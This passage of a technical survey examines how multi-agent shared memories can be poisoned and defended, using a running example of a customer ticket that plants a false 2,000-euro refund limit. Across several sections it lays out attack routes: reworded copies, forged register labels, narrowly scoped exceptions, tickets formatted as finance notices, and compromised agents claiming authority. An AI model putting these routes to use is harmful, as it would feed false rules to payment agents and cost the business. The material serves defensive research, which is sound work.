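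CAMA then scores each candidate value h. It averages the support for h among the entries in each slot, βⱼ(h), and multiplies that average by the slot's presence and its estimated reliability, ρⱼ:

score(h) = ρ₁e₁β₁(h) + … + ρ₆e₆β₆(h).

If the ticket's slot has a reliability of 0.3 and the register's has 0.9, then 2,000 euros scores 0.3 and 200 euros scores 0.9. If the ten entries were counted separately, 2,000 euros would score 2.7 and win.

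CAMA can also take up to three further steps when the evidence is thin. It can rephrase the query, which might recover a register entry that the ticket's notes had crowded out, or follow a recorded link to an entry's parent, which may reveal that two notes have the same origin.

Lin and colleagues tested CAMA on three memory benchmarks to which they had added paraphrases and summaries of existing entries. They then looked at cases where related entries for a wrong answer outnumbered independent entries for the right one. With the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, these were the results on MemoryAgentBench:

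| Method | Right answer despite being outnumbered (%) | Answer changed when copies were added (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 33.5 | 44.8 |
| Mem0 | 49.6 | 24.1 |
| MADAM-RAG (agents debate conflicting documents) | 60.7 | 15.3 |
| CAMA without grouping | 48.2 | 32.7 |
| CAMA without recorded links as a guide | 63.4 | 13.8 |
| CAMA | 71.2 | 7.8 |

CAMA also led on the other two benchmarks, where it found the outnumbered answer in 67.4 and 62.1 per cent of cases. The grouping accounts for much of the gain. CAMA used 4.2 model calls per question, compared with one for plain retrieval.

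These tests measure resistance to honest repetition. Nobody tried to deceive the network, and Lin and colleagues had trained it on data with the same kinds of paraphrase. An attacker could spread the false limit over a ticket, a web page and an email that look unrelated, and each might get its own slot and add to the score. Repetition could also raise the reliability estimate, which averages over a slot's entries and accounts for each writer's past reliability. If a well-regarded support lead repeats the ticket's figure, the ticket's slot may look more reliable even though the number of sources has not changed.

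### How a group changes what an agent remembers

CAMA corrects for repetition when an agent consults the memory, but repetition can also change what an agent believes before it writes anything. Xu, An and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively*, call this the Mandela effect, after the widespread false memory that Nelson Mandela died in prison in the 1980s. They tested 13 models, released in 2024 and 2025, on 4,838 multiple-choice questions.

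Each model first answered alone. It then answered after a conversation in which other agents argued for the same plausible but wrong option. In one version, the other agents had no particular roles. In another, they had five: one proposed the wrong answer, one invented supporting details, one stressed that everybody agreed, one spoke as an expert, and one expressed doubts before giving in. The model answered either during the conversation or later, from a summary of it. The table shows the share of originally correct answers that became wrong:

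| Model | Group without roles, answer at once (%) | Group without roles, answer from summary (%) | Group with roles, answer at once (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 27.4 | 3.0 | 31.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 15.5 | 11.3 | 35.2 |
| GPT-4o | 46.0 | 36.5 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 67.0 | 47.7 | 68.7 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 61.7 | 85.1 | 99.5 |

Assigned roles made immediate answers worse for nine of the 13 models. Most models recovered somewhat when they answered from a summary of the conversation, but Llama3.1-8B got worse. Roles also had a lasting effect on Claude 4 Sonnet, which lost 26.6 per cent of its correct answers after a summary when roles had been assigned and 11.3 per cent when they had not.

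For several other models, the published figures for summaries of conversations with roles are inconsistent. GPT-5 answered 17.6 per cent of the questions wrongly when alone and reportedly lost only 1.7 per cent of its correct answers, so its error rate should be at most about 19 per cent, but the reported rate is 39.3 per cent. The apparent strength of GPT-5's long-term memory in that condition is therefore doubtful.

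The size of the group mattered too. For GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, one misleading agent without a role changed about 37 per cent of correct answers, and seven changed about 56 per cent. The extra agents had no independent knowledge of the answer, so the increase came from agreement and invented detail. When the agents had roles, the effect peaked at six agents and then declined. Xu, An and colleagues suggest that a large, well-coordinated group makes the model suspicious, although they did not test that explanation separately.

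They also told models to settle on their own answer before considering the group's, which cut GPT-4o's losses from 56.0 to 17.0 per cent when the group had roles. This would do little for the refund limit, because no model knows it from training and the payment agent would have no answer of its own to keep. Training Llama3.1-8B only to resist false consensus also made it lose 38.5 per cent of its correct answers when the group was right. Adding examples of helpful groups to the training reduced that figure to 1.1 per cent, while losses to misleading groups with roles were 21.5 per cent.

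Unlike the tests of CAMA, this study involves deliberate deception. But the attacker controls every other participant in the conversation, not just one ticket-reading agent. The results for a single misleading agent apply more closely to the refund case.

### The Correlated Promotion Benchmark

Admission is the decision whether to let a proposed claim into shared memory. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares rules for making this decision in live teams of agents. Its Correlated Promotion Benchmark follows each claim from its source document to the answer of an agent that relies on the memory.

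Each run has six agents and lasts six rounds. In each round, the agents receive documents, read the claims already in the store and propose new ones, citing the documents behind them. For each proposed claim, an admission policy then either admits it, requests more evidence, keeps it private or abstains. Other agents can see only admitted claims. At the end, a separate agent, the reader, answers a question using only the store.

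All the facts are invented, so no model can have learned the answers in training. The researchers also know which documents copy which. In one scenario, one web page reports that a county board has appointed Petra Kyle as its head, and another names Maro Dain. Two rounds later, an official register confirms Kyle.

The researchers ran 100 configurations with each of four models: Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Claude Opus 5. Two policies served as limits, one admitting everything and one admitting nothing. The other six work as follows:

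- Majority vote admits a claim if a cited source supports it and nothing visible contradicts it.
- The model judge reads the claim, its sources and the stored claims, then chooses an action.
- Three independence rules look for separate support. One merges near-duplicates and requires two remaining groups of sources, another is DEPEN, and the third sends correlated support for review.
- The source-type gate admits a claim only if it has fresh support from an authoritative type of document, such as a register, and no contradiction.

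The table shows the percentages of false and true claims that each policy admitted. The independence rules made identical decisions on the first three models. For Claude Opus 5, the table reports results for the rule that requires two groups.

| Policy | Qwen: false / true | Gemma: false / true | Llama: false / true | Claude: false / true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit everything | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
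| Majority vote | 100 / 96.4 | 64.9 / 45.9 | 10.8 / 10.0 | 67.2 / 52.9 |
| Model judge | 100 / 100 | 98.8 / 97.5 | 32.5 / 32.3 | 47.3 / 43.5 |
| Independence rules | 30.6 / 12.7 | 25.8 / 12.3 | 11.9 / 5.1 | 25.0 / 10.8 |
| Source-type gate | 16.1 / 48.1 | 14.5 / 46.3 | 13.7 / 13.3 | 12.0 / 34.8 |

A policy can reject most false claims and still let a falsehood into memory. With Llama, majority vote rejected 89 per cent of false claims, yet the reader consulted a store containing a falsehood 98 per cent as often as it did when the policy admitted everything. Llama's agents often repeated the same claims, and a single admitted copy was enough to put a falsehood in the store. An attacker who can keep submitting the same claim would benefit in the same way.

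The reader's answers are therefore a better measure of harm. The table gives the ranges across the four models. The last column covers only scenarios that contained a true value.

| Policy | Reader gave the false value (%) | Reader gave the true value (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Admit everything | 32–47 | 65–77 |
| Majority vote | 34–45 | 62–77 |
| Model judge | 19–45 | 40–78 |
| Independence rules | 11–18 | 13–17 |
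| Source-type gate | 6–9 | 58–65 |

Only the source-type gate kept false answers low on every model and still let the reader answer most questions. The gate depended on having an authoritative document. In scenarios that combined a background fact with a later report, it admitted nothing and the reader never gave the true value.

The independence rules rejected most true claims because those claims usually had only one source. A rule that requires two independent sources would also reject the genuine refund limit, which only finance sets, unless finance had published it twice. The comparison is somewhat unfair to these rules because the main runs included reworded copies of false claims but none of true ones.

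In a separate test, the model judges assessed 400 fixed cases. The correct action in each case followed a fixed rule requiring two independent sources, so accuracy here means agreement with that rule. Claude Opus 5 admitted 7.7 per cent of the claims it should have withheld, compared with 22.8 to 28.5 per cent for the other three models. But it also withheld many claims it should have admitted, and its overall accuracy, 41.2 per cent, was the lowest of the four. Two simple statistical models trained on similar cases reached about 65 per cent, which suggests that the evidence contains patterns that none of the hand-written rules use.

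### Rewording and source labels

Some runs gave an agent a false document and a copy of it at the same time. The copy was either word for word, reworded, or reworded and labelled as a register document. The results below combine all four models, except for the last two rows, which cover Qwen and Claude Opus 5. They show how often the reader then gave the false value:

| Policy | Exact copy (%) | Reworded copy (%) | Reworded copy labelled as a register (%) |
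|---|---|---|---|
| Admit everything | 95 | 85 | 85 |
| Majority vote | 88 | 85 | 78 |
| Model judge | 63 | 67 | 73 |
| Two independent groups | 0 | 68 | 75 |
| DEPEN | 0 | 65 | 72 |
| Source-type gate | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Grouping by meaning | 0 | 10 | 15 |
| Perfect knowledge of copying | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The independence rules recognised copies by their surface similarity, so rewording a source could make it look like two. Grouping claims by meaning worked much better. The source-type gate ignored both kinds of web copy, but false answers rose from 0 to 70 per cent when the reworded copy had the register label.

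The gate therefore depends on accurate labels. The researchers assigned the labels themselves, so the test shows what happens after a false document gets an authoritative label, but not how easily an attacker could get one. Authenticated channels would stop a customer from choosing the label, but a customer's ticket routed through finance's case system could still be labeled authoritative.

None of these runs included an adversary who watched the policy and adapted to it. The falsehoods came from fixed documents, which could equally represent honest errors. An attacker could choose whichever form of copy the policy admits, so the averages above probably understate the risk from a deliberate attack.

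### Mem0 and A-MemGuard as admission checks

Li, Wang and colleagues also ran parts of two published systems in the same teams. Mem0 extracts facts from incoming text and merges them with similar memories. When the policy admitted everything, Mem0 merged 67 per cent of the admitted claims in runs with Gemma and 86 per cent in runs with Llama, but it mostly merged false claims into existing false memories. The reader gave the false value in 32 to 51 per cent of runs, about as often as without Mem0. When the source-type gate was applied before Mem0, the reader did so in 6 to 9 per cent of runs, so the protection came from the gate.

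A-MemGuard checks whether a claim is consistent with its cited sources and the five closest stored claims. It rejected 18 per cent of false claims with Llama, 1 per cent with Gemma and none with Qwen or Claude Opus 5. With Claude Opus 5, it kept about half of all claims private, but none of those were false. Each false claim came with a document that supported it, so the check found no inconsistency.

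A-MemGuard did halve the success rate of planted memories on GPT-5.6-terra in the SAFE-Mem evaluation. It can help when false content conflicts with the content around it, but a claim derived from a ticket agrees with that ticket. Checking the refund limit against the ticket would only confirm that the agent had copied the number correctly.

### An uncontested falsehood

In 553 tests where the store held one false claim on a subject and no true one, the reader gave the false value 97 to 99 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Its instructions described the store as vetted and told it to use nothing else, which explains much of this result. Many real agents rely on their memory in a similar way, because they have no other source for a company's internal rules.

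A true claim alongside the false one helped considerably. The reader gave only the false value in 15 per cent of 160 tests and mentioned both values in another 29 per cent. With three or more false claims beside one true claim, it gave only the false value in 42 per cent of 24 tests. This protection appeared only in scenarios where an authoritative document arrived later to settle a conflict.

The agents often repeated what they read in the shared memory, but this did little harm in the test. When the researchers stopped Claude Opus 5's agents from reading the memory, the number of claims they proposed fell by about three-quarters, from 8.3 to 2.2 per run. The number of false claims written across 60 runs fell only from 28 to 27, because the falsehoods came from the original documents. This test used the policy that admits everything. Repetition could do more damage under a policy that counts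 support, but nobody tested that.

### Why perfect copy detection does not establish truth

The last row of the copying table comes from a version of the independence vote that had exact information about which documents were copies. It rejected every copy, whether the claim was true or false. When a second document restated a claim independently, it admitted 95 per cent of false claims and 90 per cent of true ones. Each of those two figures comes from only 20 runs, ten on each of two models, but the reason is general, because knowing that two sources are independent does not show whether they are right.

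Independent sources can all be wrong, so their agreement is strong evidence only if each source is reliable enough. In the earlier arithmetic, ten independent reports multiplied the odds by 58 because each was more likely to be right than wrong. If each report were equally likely whether or not the limit was 2,000, it would multiply the odds by 1, and no number of such reports would change them. Copy detection prevents the same evidence from being counted twice, but there must still be some other reason to trust the sources, such as finance's authority over the refund limit.

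Real systems also cannot always detect copying. The agents were told to declare any stored claim they relied on, but Qwen's agents declared none in 78 proposals. Logging what an agent retrieved is more reliable, but it shows only what the agent could have copied.

### EquiMem: measuring how a claim changes retrieval

*EquiMem* (Meng, Narvekar and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for teams of agents that debate a task and share a memory. One agent proposes an entry, and the others audit it. The method decides whether to admit the entry without counting votes or asking a model to judge the claim.

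Meng and colleagues treat the debate as a game and argue that voting gives auditors poor incentives. Checking a claim takes effort, but in a large group one vote seldom changes the result, so an auditor may approve everything. Auditors may also collude with the proposer or reject every claim. EquiMem therefore uses the searches auditors were already going to make instead of their opinions.

For a memory that stores text as vectors, EquiMem computes two scores. The detection score falls if the new entry would sit close to an unusually large number of existing ones, since such an entry could appear in many searches. For the alignment score, EquiMem picks one pending search at random from each auditor and compares the results with and without the new entry. The score falls as the results change more. The combined score is

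ρ = √(detection × alignment),

and EquiMem admits the entry if ρ reaches the running median of recent scores. In a memory that stores facts as a network of links, it instead checks whether a new link fits the existing links and paths.

In one published example, a memory records that Alice moved to Boston and later took a job at a technology company. An agent guesses that she works in San Francisco, and nobody objects. But the guess displaces the Boston entry in an auditor's search results. EquiMem rejects the guess because its detection score of 0.61 and alignment score of 0.26 give a combined score of 0.40, below the threshold of 0.51.

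EquiMem would probably reject the 2,000-euro claim for the same reason, if an auditor happened to search for the refund limit. But EquiMem protects whatever is already in the store. Finance's change to 250 euros could disrupt the same search and fail the same test, and a ticket's false limit could keep out the register's figure if the ticket arrived first. EquiMem has no authority tiers, so it can't tell these cases apart. When the memory is nearly empty, both scores can be 1, so EquiMem admits almost anything.

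Admitted entries keep their score as a trust weight. EquiMem uses this weight to shorten an entry's vector, which is meant to make the entry less likely to appear in searches. But shortening a vector does not change its angle, so this has no effect in a memory that ranks entries by cosine similarity alone.

In the main tests, EquiMem had the best result in all 48 combinations of four memories, three debate systems and four tasks. For example, with the Voyager memory and the AutoGen debate system, accuracy on multi-step questions was 32.3 per cent without protection, 42.1 with A-MemGuard and 56.4 with EquiMem. EquiMem added less than 5 per cent to running time, compared with 50 to 94 per cent for defences that call a model. Meng and colleagues say it also came first with two other models, but in their figures a filter for unusual text is slightly ahead in two of the 16 comparisons.

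These tests had no attackers, so they concern mistakes that agents make on their own. EquiMem can miss such mistakes when the agents share them. In another example, four of five auditors ran a model that tended to associate new jobs with New York. Their searches reflected that assumption, and EquiMem admitted a false entry that placed Alice's job there.

Meng and colleagues also tested deliberate attackers by making one, two or three of six agents hostile. These agents planted false entries or submitted misleading searches. With EquiMem, task performance fell by 2 to 5 per cent with one hostile agent and by 9 to 16 per cent with three. With either the filter for unusual text or a model that judged each entry, it fell by 19 to 35 per cent with three hostile agents, and the team often did worse than with no memory.

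This is stronger evidence about attackers than the other designs offer. However, the published attack on vector memories places a false entry near the centre of the existing ones, where EquiMem's detection score is meant to catch it. The attack on linked memories produces links that one of EquiMem's checks is meant to catch. An attacker who set out to pass those checks might do better. The tests also measured task success, not how often a false entry replaced an established fact.

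### Signs of coordinated writing

A defence can also look for signs that several entries belong to one campaign. *MemShield* (Deshmukh and Das, 2026) checks whether retrieved entries have overlapping writers, were written in bursts or were written in similar circumstances, and sends borderline cases to a model judge. In tests of deliberate poisoning with 12 attacks across 48 combinations of models, search methods and datasets, the median share of attacks detected rose from 30 to 100 per cent, with an upper bound of about 8.2 per cent on the average false-alarm rate.

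These signs are useful against an attacker who needs many entries to outnumber or crowd out the true ones. They could be ambiguous at the refund desk, where one agent writes a note about every ticket, so many honest entries share a writer and arrive together on busy days. The store would have to record the customer behind each note. An attacker could also write more slowly, and a single false ticket would leave no pattern of coordination.

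## Arbitration between conflicting claims

No admission check keeps out every false claim, so a shared memory will sometimes hold two values for one subject. Arbitration determines which one the memory treats as current. If the memory contains both the register's 200 euros and the ticket's 2,000, for example, arbitration determines which figure the payment agent receives. This can happen only after the memory system has detected that the two claims concern the same thing.

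### Matching claims to the same subject

Matching claims is harder when agents label the same subject differently. One agent may write "refund limit per order" and another "largest refund for one purchase". *MemTxn* (2026) describes a memory that compares labels by their Jaccard similarity, the number of elements two labels share divided by the number of distinct elements across both. Two labels count as the same subject if they match exactly or score at least 0.6. If the elements are words, "maximum refund per order" shares three of five with "refund limit per order" and just meets the threshold. "Largest refund for one purchase" shares only one of eight, so the memory would keep both figures without detecting a conflict. When labels do match, the newest claim takes precedence, a rule that *MemTxn* limits to settings where the order of events defines the right answer.

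Zhou and colleagues measured how often this step goes wrong in LatticeMind, their conflict-handling memory. For software projects, it files each claim by entity, attribute, code branch and environment, and claims compete only if all four match. The researchers trained a model to extract claims from notes, compare pairs of claims and update the memory, then tested it on five unseen project histories. Comparing and updating scored a perfect 1.00 on all five. Extraction averaged 0.30 on a scale where 1 means no missed and no spurious claims, and it scored zero on one project because the model often filed notes under the wrong entity. Choosing the entity and attribute before the value raised the extraction average to 0.48. The rules for resolving conflicts worked, but many claims reached them under the wrong label or not at all.

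An attacker can exploit this by choosing the scope of a claim. Suppose the attacker writes in the ticket that the limit is 2,000 euros "for orders delayed by the March strike". Because rules often have exceptions, the memory may file this as a separate subject, compatible with the general limit of 200 euros. Both claims then remain current without arbitration. A payment agent that reads both will probably apply the narrower one to a delayed order, as a person would.

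Arbitration has to account for scope because some rules differ from place to place. *MELD* (Lovén, Sauvola and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol for combining the memories of separate agents that makes scope part of each claim's identity. In its example, an EU rule and a US rule on keeping customer data have identical wording but stay separate because each governs its own territory.

MELD tests for contradiction before it considers scope, which catches some conflicts that a scoped label would hide. It compares each new claim with the stored claim closest in meaning, and files the new one as unrelated only if their similarity is below 0.12. On 104 constructed pairs, lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.12 raised the share of contradictions caught from 23 to 96 per cent, although about a quarter of the conflicts reported at 0.12 were false alarms. MELD examines at most two stored claims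 for each new one, so it can miss a conflict with a third. It might also find no contradiction between a general limit and an exception to it.

Some conflicts are even harder to detect by matching claims. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) cites the STALE benchmark for cases where a later observation invalidates an earlier memory without explicitly negating it. For example, a ticket might read "Finance now reimburses delayed orders in full," which bears on the refund limit without mentioning it.

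The retailer can avoid much of this by keeping a fixed list of subjects that payments depend on and having the payment agent look up exactly those. The agent then never reads claims under other labels, so they do no harm. An exception to the refund limit should also require as much authority as the limit itself. Otherwise, anyone who can write exceptions can override the limit case by case.

### Weighted rules

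Once two claims meet, the memory needs a rule for choosing between them. One family of rules gives each claim a weight and adds up the support for each value:

support(v) = sum of w(c), over all claims c that assert v.

Suppose a top-tier claim has a weight of 10 and a bottom-tier claim a weight of 1. The register's single entry gives 200 euros a support of 10. Ten notes from tickets give 2,000 euros the same support, and an eleventh makes it win. Raising the top weight to 1,000 raises the number of notes needed to win to 1,001, which an attacker with a script could still supply. Lin and colleagues reduce the problem by counting underlying sources instead of entries, but enough apparently separate sources can still win.

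Adding up weights lets many weak reports correct a strong one. This suits facts that nobody sets, such as whether a courier's depot is closed, but not the refund limit, which is whatever finance has decided.

Weights can also combine different properties of a single claim. Jlassi and colleagues do this in their Conflict Resolution Tracer (CRT), software that decides between conflicting writes without using a language model. Each claim gets a score

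Ψ = (R + C + T)/3,

where R is recency, C is the strength of the verified evidence and T is the writer's track record on that type of subject. R starts at 1 and by default halves every 24 hours. C is 0.90 for a database record and 0.30 for an agent's bare assertion, and T is 0.5 for a writer with no record. If two scores differ by less than 0.05, CRT leaves the existing claim active and stores the new one as pending.

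Repetition does not add to this score, but recency can outweigh authority. The register's entry is 50 days old when the ticket-reading agent writes, so its recency is almost zero. With neutral track records and fully relevant evidence, the register's entry scores (0 + 0.90 + 0.5)/3 ≈ 0.47 and the agent's new claim scores (1 + 0.30 + 0.5)/3 = 0.60, so the 2,000-euro limit wins. Under these settings, a database record beats a fresh assertion for about 21 hours. The conflict then counts as unresolved until the record is two days old, after which the record loses. A perfect track record for the register would only make the conflict unresolved. The retailer would have to lengthen the half-life to at least 58 days for the register's entry to win here.

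CRT's evidence scale also causes difficulty because it assigns the maximum value of 1.00 to user input verified by the system's gateway, ranking it above a database record. That is reasonable for an assistant with one owner, but the users at a refund desk include customers, whose verified messages would count as better evidence of the refund limit than finance's own database.

In the published tests, CRT made wrong overwrites in a smaller share of decided cases than last-write-wins did, at 3.9 per cent against 12.2 on the question-answering set and 12.7 per cent against 23.3 on the synthetic memory test. This was partly because CRT decided fewer cases. It settled 21 per cent of the question-answering cases and 58 per cent of the synthetic ones, while last-write-wins settled 89 and 97 per cent. The question-answering test also held recency constant, so it could not reveal the weakness in the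 refund case.

### Strict ranking

The other family of rules compares properties one at a time and moves to the next only in case of a tie. With authority first, then recency, then evidence, claim c beats claim d if

- c has the higher authority tier on the subject; or
- the tiers are equal and c is newer; or
- the tiers and times are equal and c has stronger evidence.

Mathematicians call this a lexicographic order because dictionaries sort words the same way, comparing later letters only when the earlier ones match. The register's entry therefore outranks the ticket's claim at the first step, however many such claims the store contains.

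Several agent memories use strict rankings, but they put different things first. *SEPM* (2026), a memory for teams of agents that work through shared tasks, ranks official records first, followed by tool observations, verified files, and agents' own inferences. *Not All Memories Are Equal* (2026) ranks a team's memories above an individual agent's. The table also includes LatticeMind's rule for software projects and the rule MELD proposes for settling contradictions.

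| System | Compared first | Then | Then |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SEPM* | type of source | date, if both claims have the same source | a fresh observation |
| *Not All Memories Are Equal* | team or individual memory | still valid or outdated | date |
| LatticeMind | type of evidence | date | a language model's judgement |
| MELD | authority | date | weight of evidence |

The choice of first step in arbitration determines what an attacker has to fake. If team memory always outranks individual memory, a payment agent that had privately noted the register's figure would replace it with a false one from the team's store. *SEPM* is vulnerable even before its first step, because it discards evidence with a confidence below 0.70. It would discard a blurred scan of a finance memo if the scan's confidence were 0.60, and a tool's output repeating the ticket's figure could then win.

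Under strict ranking, if finance's clerk mistypes the limit, no amount of correct information from lower tiers can change the current value. Strict ranking also depends on correct tier labels. A single false claim wrongly placed in the top tier would immediately override the register's entry because it is newer, whereas under the weighted rule it would only tie. Strict ranking is still the better choice for the refund limit, since the retailer can guard a few top-tier channels more easily than it can limit the number of tickets.

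Using recency as the second criterion also means that when two equally ranked sources disagree, such as finance's register and handbook, the later one wins. *SEPM* avoids this by requesting a new observation when different sources conflict.

### Belief revision and the priority of new information

A memory that ranks by authority sometimes refuses to believe what it has just been told. The classical theory of belief revision did not allow for this. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published it in 1985, and it is known as AGM after their initials. It describes how a rational agent with a set of beliefs K should change them on learning a new proposition A. The result is a new set, K∗A, which must meet several postulates. Two of them decide the refund case:

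- Success: A belongs to K∗A.
- Consistency: if A is consistent, so is K∗A.

Suppose K contains "the limit is 200 euros" and the rule that there is only one limit. If A is "the limit is 2,000 euros" and the agent keeps the rule, Success requires the new set to contain A, and Consistency then requires the agent to remove "the limit is 200 euros".

AGM ranks beliefs by how firmly the agent holds them, which philosophers call entrenchment. But the ranking only determines which old beliefs the agent gives up when they conflict with a new one, and the agent always accepts the new belief. *From Doyle to AGM* (2026), a survey of the field, lists this among the standard criticisms of AGM, along with the lack of an internal way to mark where a belief came from.

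Later theorists dropped Success, which gave rise to non-prioritised revision. In the credibility-limited version, which Sven Ove Hansson and three co-authors set out in 2001, the agent first checks whether the input belongs to a set C of credible propositions:

K∘A = K∗A if A is in C, and K otherwise.

Makinson's screened revision (1997) instead protects a core of existing beliefs and rejects any input that contradicts it. If the 200-euro limit is in the core, the ticket has no effect, but finance's own change to 250 euros also fails unless somebody first removes the old limit from the core.

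The set C has a similar drawback for a shared memory, because it contains propositions without their sources. "The limit is 2,000 euros" is either credible or not regardless of who asserts it, but the memory should accept it from finance during a sale and reject it from a ticket. The test therefore has to apply to a claim together with its source. One such test replaces an old claim with a new one if the new claim's source ranks at least as high on the subject as the old claim's source, and otherwise keeps the old claim. This amounts to ranking claims by authority and then by recency.

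### Park's application to agent memory

*Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents* (Park, 2026) applies AGM to Kumiho, a memory system that Park's company offers as a cloud service. Kumiho stores each belief as an item with a series of permanent revisions, and a tag marks the current one. To revise a belief, an agent writes a new revision, links it to the one it supersedes and moves the tag. Park proves that this operation satisfies Success and the other basic AGM postulates in a simple logic. The software also passed all 49 scenarios in a test of whether it follows these postulates.

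In the refund-limit example, the attacker needs Success, because it guarantees that the new figure becomes current when the ticket-reading agent revises the refund-limit item. Kumiho's perfect test result shows that it follows AGM but gives no evidence that it resists an override. An access rule outside the revision operation would have to stop the agent from revising that item.

The proofs also do not cover matching, the choice of which item to revise. This happens before the formal operation begins, and Park describes it as a decision for the agent. The logic treats statements under different items as independent, so the memory can hold both "refund limit: 200 euros" and "refund ceiling: 2,000 euros" and still count as consistent.

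Park leaves open how to rank beliefs by entrenchment and considers three candidates: how recent a belief is, how many other beliefs depend on it, and a confidence score from a language model. Park finds fault with all three and suggests that different kinds of belief need different criteria, such as recency for preferences and evidential support for facts. The candidates do not include the authority of the source. Adding it would not be enough, because the Success postulate would still require the ticket's claim to be accepted.

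### LatticeMind

LatticeMind resolves contradictions when agents write to memory, so later readers do not have to settle the same dispute again. Every claim starts as proposed. Fixed checks can mark it as contested, and a language model called the reconciler can mark it as confirmed or superseded. A superseded claim cannot return to an earlier status, so if the 2,000-euro claim superseded the register's entry, finance would have to write its figure again as a new claim.

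Zhou and colleagues tested two versions of the system, and the two sets of results support different conclusions. The version for software projects scores each claim by its evidence. A code change or an emergency fix gets 60 points, an observed configuration 45, an observation of the running system 40, an experiment on a side branch 25, a human note 12 and an observation marked as stale 4. Any claim that cites a commit (a recorded code change) gets another 40. The claim with the higher score wins. If the scores are tied, the newer claim wins, and a language model decides only if the claims are also equally recent. The system compares individual claims and merges repeated ones into one entry, so repetition does not raise the score.

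The researchers tested this version on invented project histories full of outdated notes and strictly limited how much text the memory could pass to the reader. In the authority-overwrite scenarios, where stale notes and old documentation contradicted facts backed by code, LatticeMind scored 0.83, compared with 0.25 for a memory that joined all the notes together. Across all scenarios, LatticeMind scored 0.83, compared with 0.70 for a summary that a model updated after each session. LatticeMind's gain over that summary came from questions about where facts came from and when they changed. Both scored 0.78 on questions that tested whether stale claims stayed out of the answer. On two histories from a real software project, LatticeMind scored 0.51, compared with 0.61 for a one-pass summary.

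The other version handled ConflictBank, a public set of questions with contradictory evidence. Three agents each read one of three sources and extracted claims, fixed checks flagged the conflicts, and the reconciler chose between the claims. The main test removed the sources' names, such as "authoritative source", and called them A, B and C. The table gives the percentage of 75 questions that each method answered correctly:

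| Method | Names visible (%) | Names hidden (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One agent reads everything | 72 | 63 |
| Majority vote | 76 | 61 |
| A model judges the answers | 68 | 60 |
| Agents debate | 57 | 45 |
| Agents' findings combined without arbitration | 44 | 32 |
| LatticeMind | 99 | 97 |

The margin is too large to be chance, but all the results come from one model, Qwen3-Max. In a smaller test on 50 questions, accuracy fell from 96 to 84 per cent without the fixed checks and to 82 per cent without the reconciler. The drop to 84 per cent was not quite statistically significant.

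Neither version was tested against an attacker, who could influence the evidence type in the ConflictBank version. There, a language model infers it from each source's own text, using clues such as citations, signs of recency and the source's description of itself. A customer can supply all of these by formatting a ticket as a finance notice with a date and a reference number. Zhou and colleagues take the small loss from hiding the names as a sign of robustness, but it also means that LatticeMind can rank sources almost as well from their text alone, which the attacker writes in the refund case.

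The numerical score has the same weakness if an agent can fill in the fields. Any entry with a non-empty commit field gets the 40-point bonus, so a human note that cites a commit scores 52, more than an observed configuration without one. To prevent this, the memory's own software would have to verify the commit and assign the evidence type from the channel. With those two changes, LatticeMind's order would come close to ranking by authority.

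### MELD

When a new claim contradicts a stored one, MELD records a link between them and leaves both active. A claim stops being active only when somebody publishes an instruction to overrule it, and the instruction takes effect only if its author has enough authority within the claim's scope. Finance could overrule the ticket's figure of 2,000 euros, but the ticket-reading agent could not overrule finance's figure of 200. Lovén and colleagues specify that contradictions should be settled by authority, then recency, then weight of evidence, but they have not automated this and regard the correct order as an open question.

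Authority also limits merging, which MELD uses for claims that appear to state the same fact in different words. It normally merges two claims if their similarity is at least 0.90, their scopes are compatible, and they do not contradict each other. But if the new claim's source has less authority than the stored claim's, MELD keeps the claims separate and records only that they are related. This is a second safeguard for the refund limit, because sentences that differ only in the amount, 200 or 2,000, look very similar. If the contradiction test missed the difference, the ticket's claim would still not merge with the register's. In the test on constructed pairs, MELD merged one of the 78 pairs that it should have kept separate.

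These protections depend on honest participants. MELD is designed to handle crashes, lost connections and delayed messages, but Lovén and colleagues leave deliberately misleading members out of its scope. All members share one secret key, so a valid message proves only that some member sent it. The sender also states its own level of authority. A compromised ticket-reading agent could therefore claim the same authority as finance and overrule the 200-euro limit. To prevent this, each member would need its own key, and an administrator would have to tie that key to a fixed level of authority.

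The evidence for MELD's arbitration is thin. The test of its tie-break was a small constructed case in which the more authoritative claim won by design. MELD's better-supported results concern agreement between copies of the memory. All copies agreed on every claim's status after each of 30 simulated network failures, compared with 11 of 30 under last-write-wins. This agreement does not protect against forgery, because the copies would agree just as reliably on a forged instruction to overrule finance.

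### A language model as arbiter

A language model can recognise conflicts that fixed rules miss. It can tell that a "ceiling" is a limit, or that reimbursing delayed orders in full is incompatible with a cap of 200 euros. LatticeMind was less accurate without its reconciler, which shows that this ability has practical value.

Models also tend to favor claims attributed to more trustworthy kinds of sources. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, showed 13 open-weight models two tables that gave different values for the same attribute of a fictional person, place or product. They attributed the tables to invented sources and measured how much the attribution changed the probability of each answer. On the whole, the models ranked government agencies above newspapers, and newspapers above private individuals and social media users.

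Repetition overturned that ranking. When the social media user's table appeared twice under the same name, all 13 models came to favour it over the government's. The average shift was 30 percentage points, although the repeated table contained no new evidence. When two different users each had a table, the shift was 34 points. Naming both users above a single table caused a shift of only 6 points, and the models still preferred the government's table. The models were therefore responding mainly to repeated text rather than to the number of sources.

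Telling the models to assess credibility and disregard repetition helped, but usually did not fully restore the original ranking. Additional training worked better. For one small model, training combined with a prompt about credibility reduced the effect of repetition from 33 to 7 points when government and social media sources conflicted. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and had to choose an answer without reasoning first, so current models may do better. The single-table result also suggests that showing the arbiter each value once, with all its sources listed beside it, could be a precaution that needs no training.

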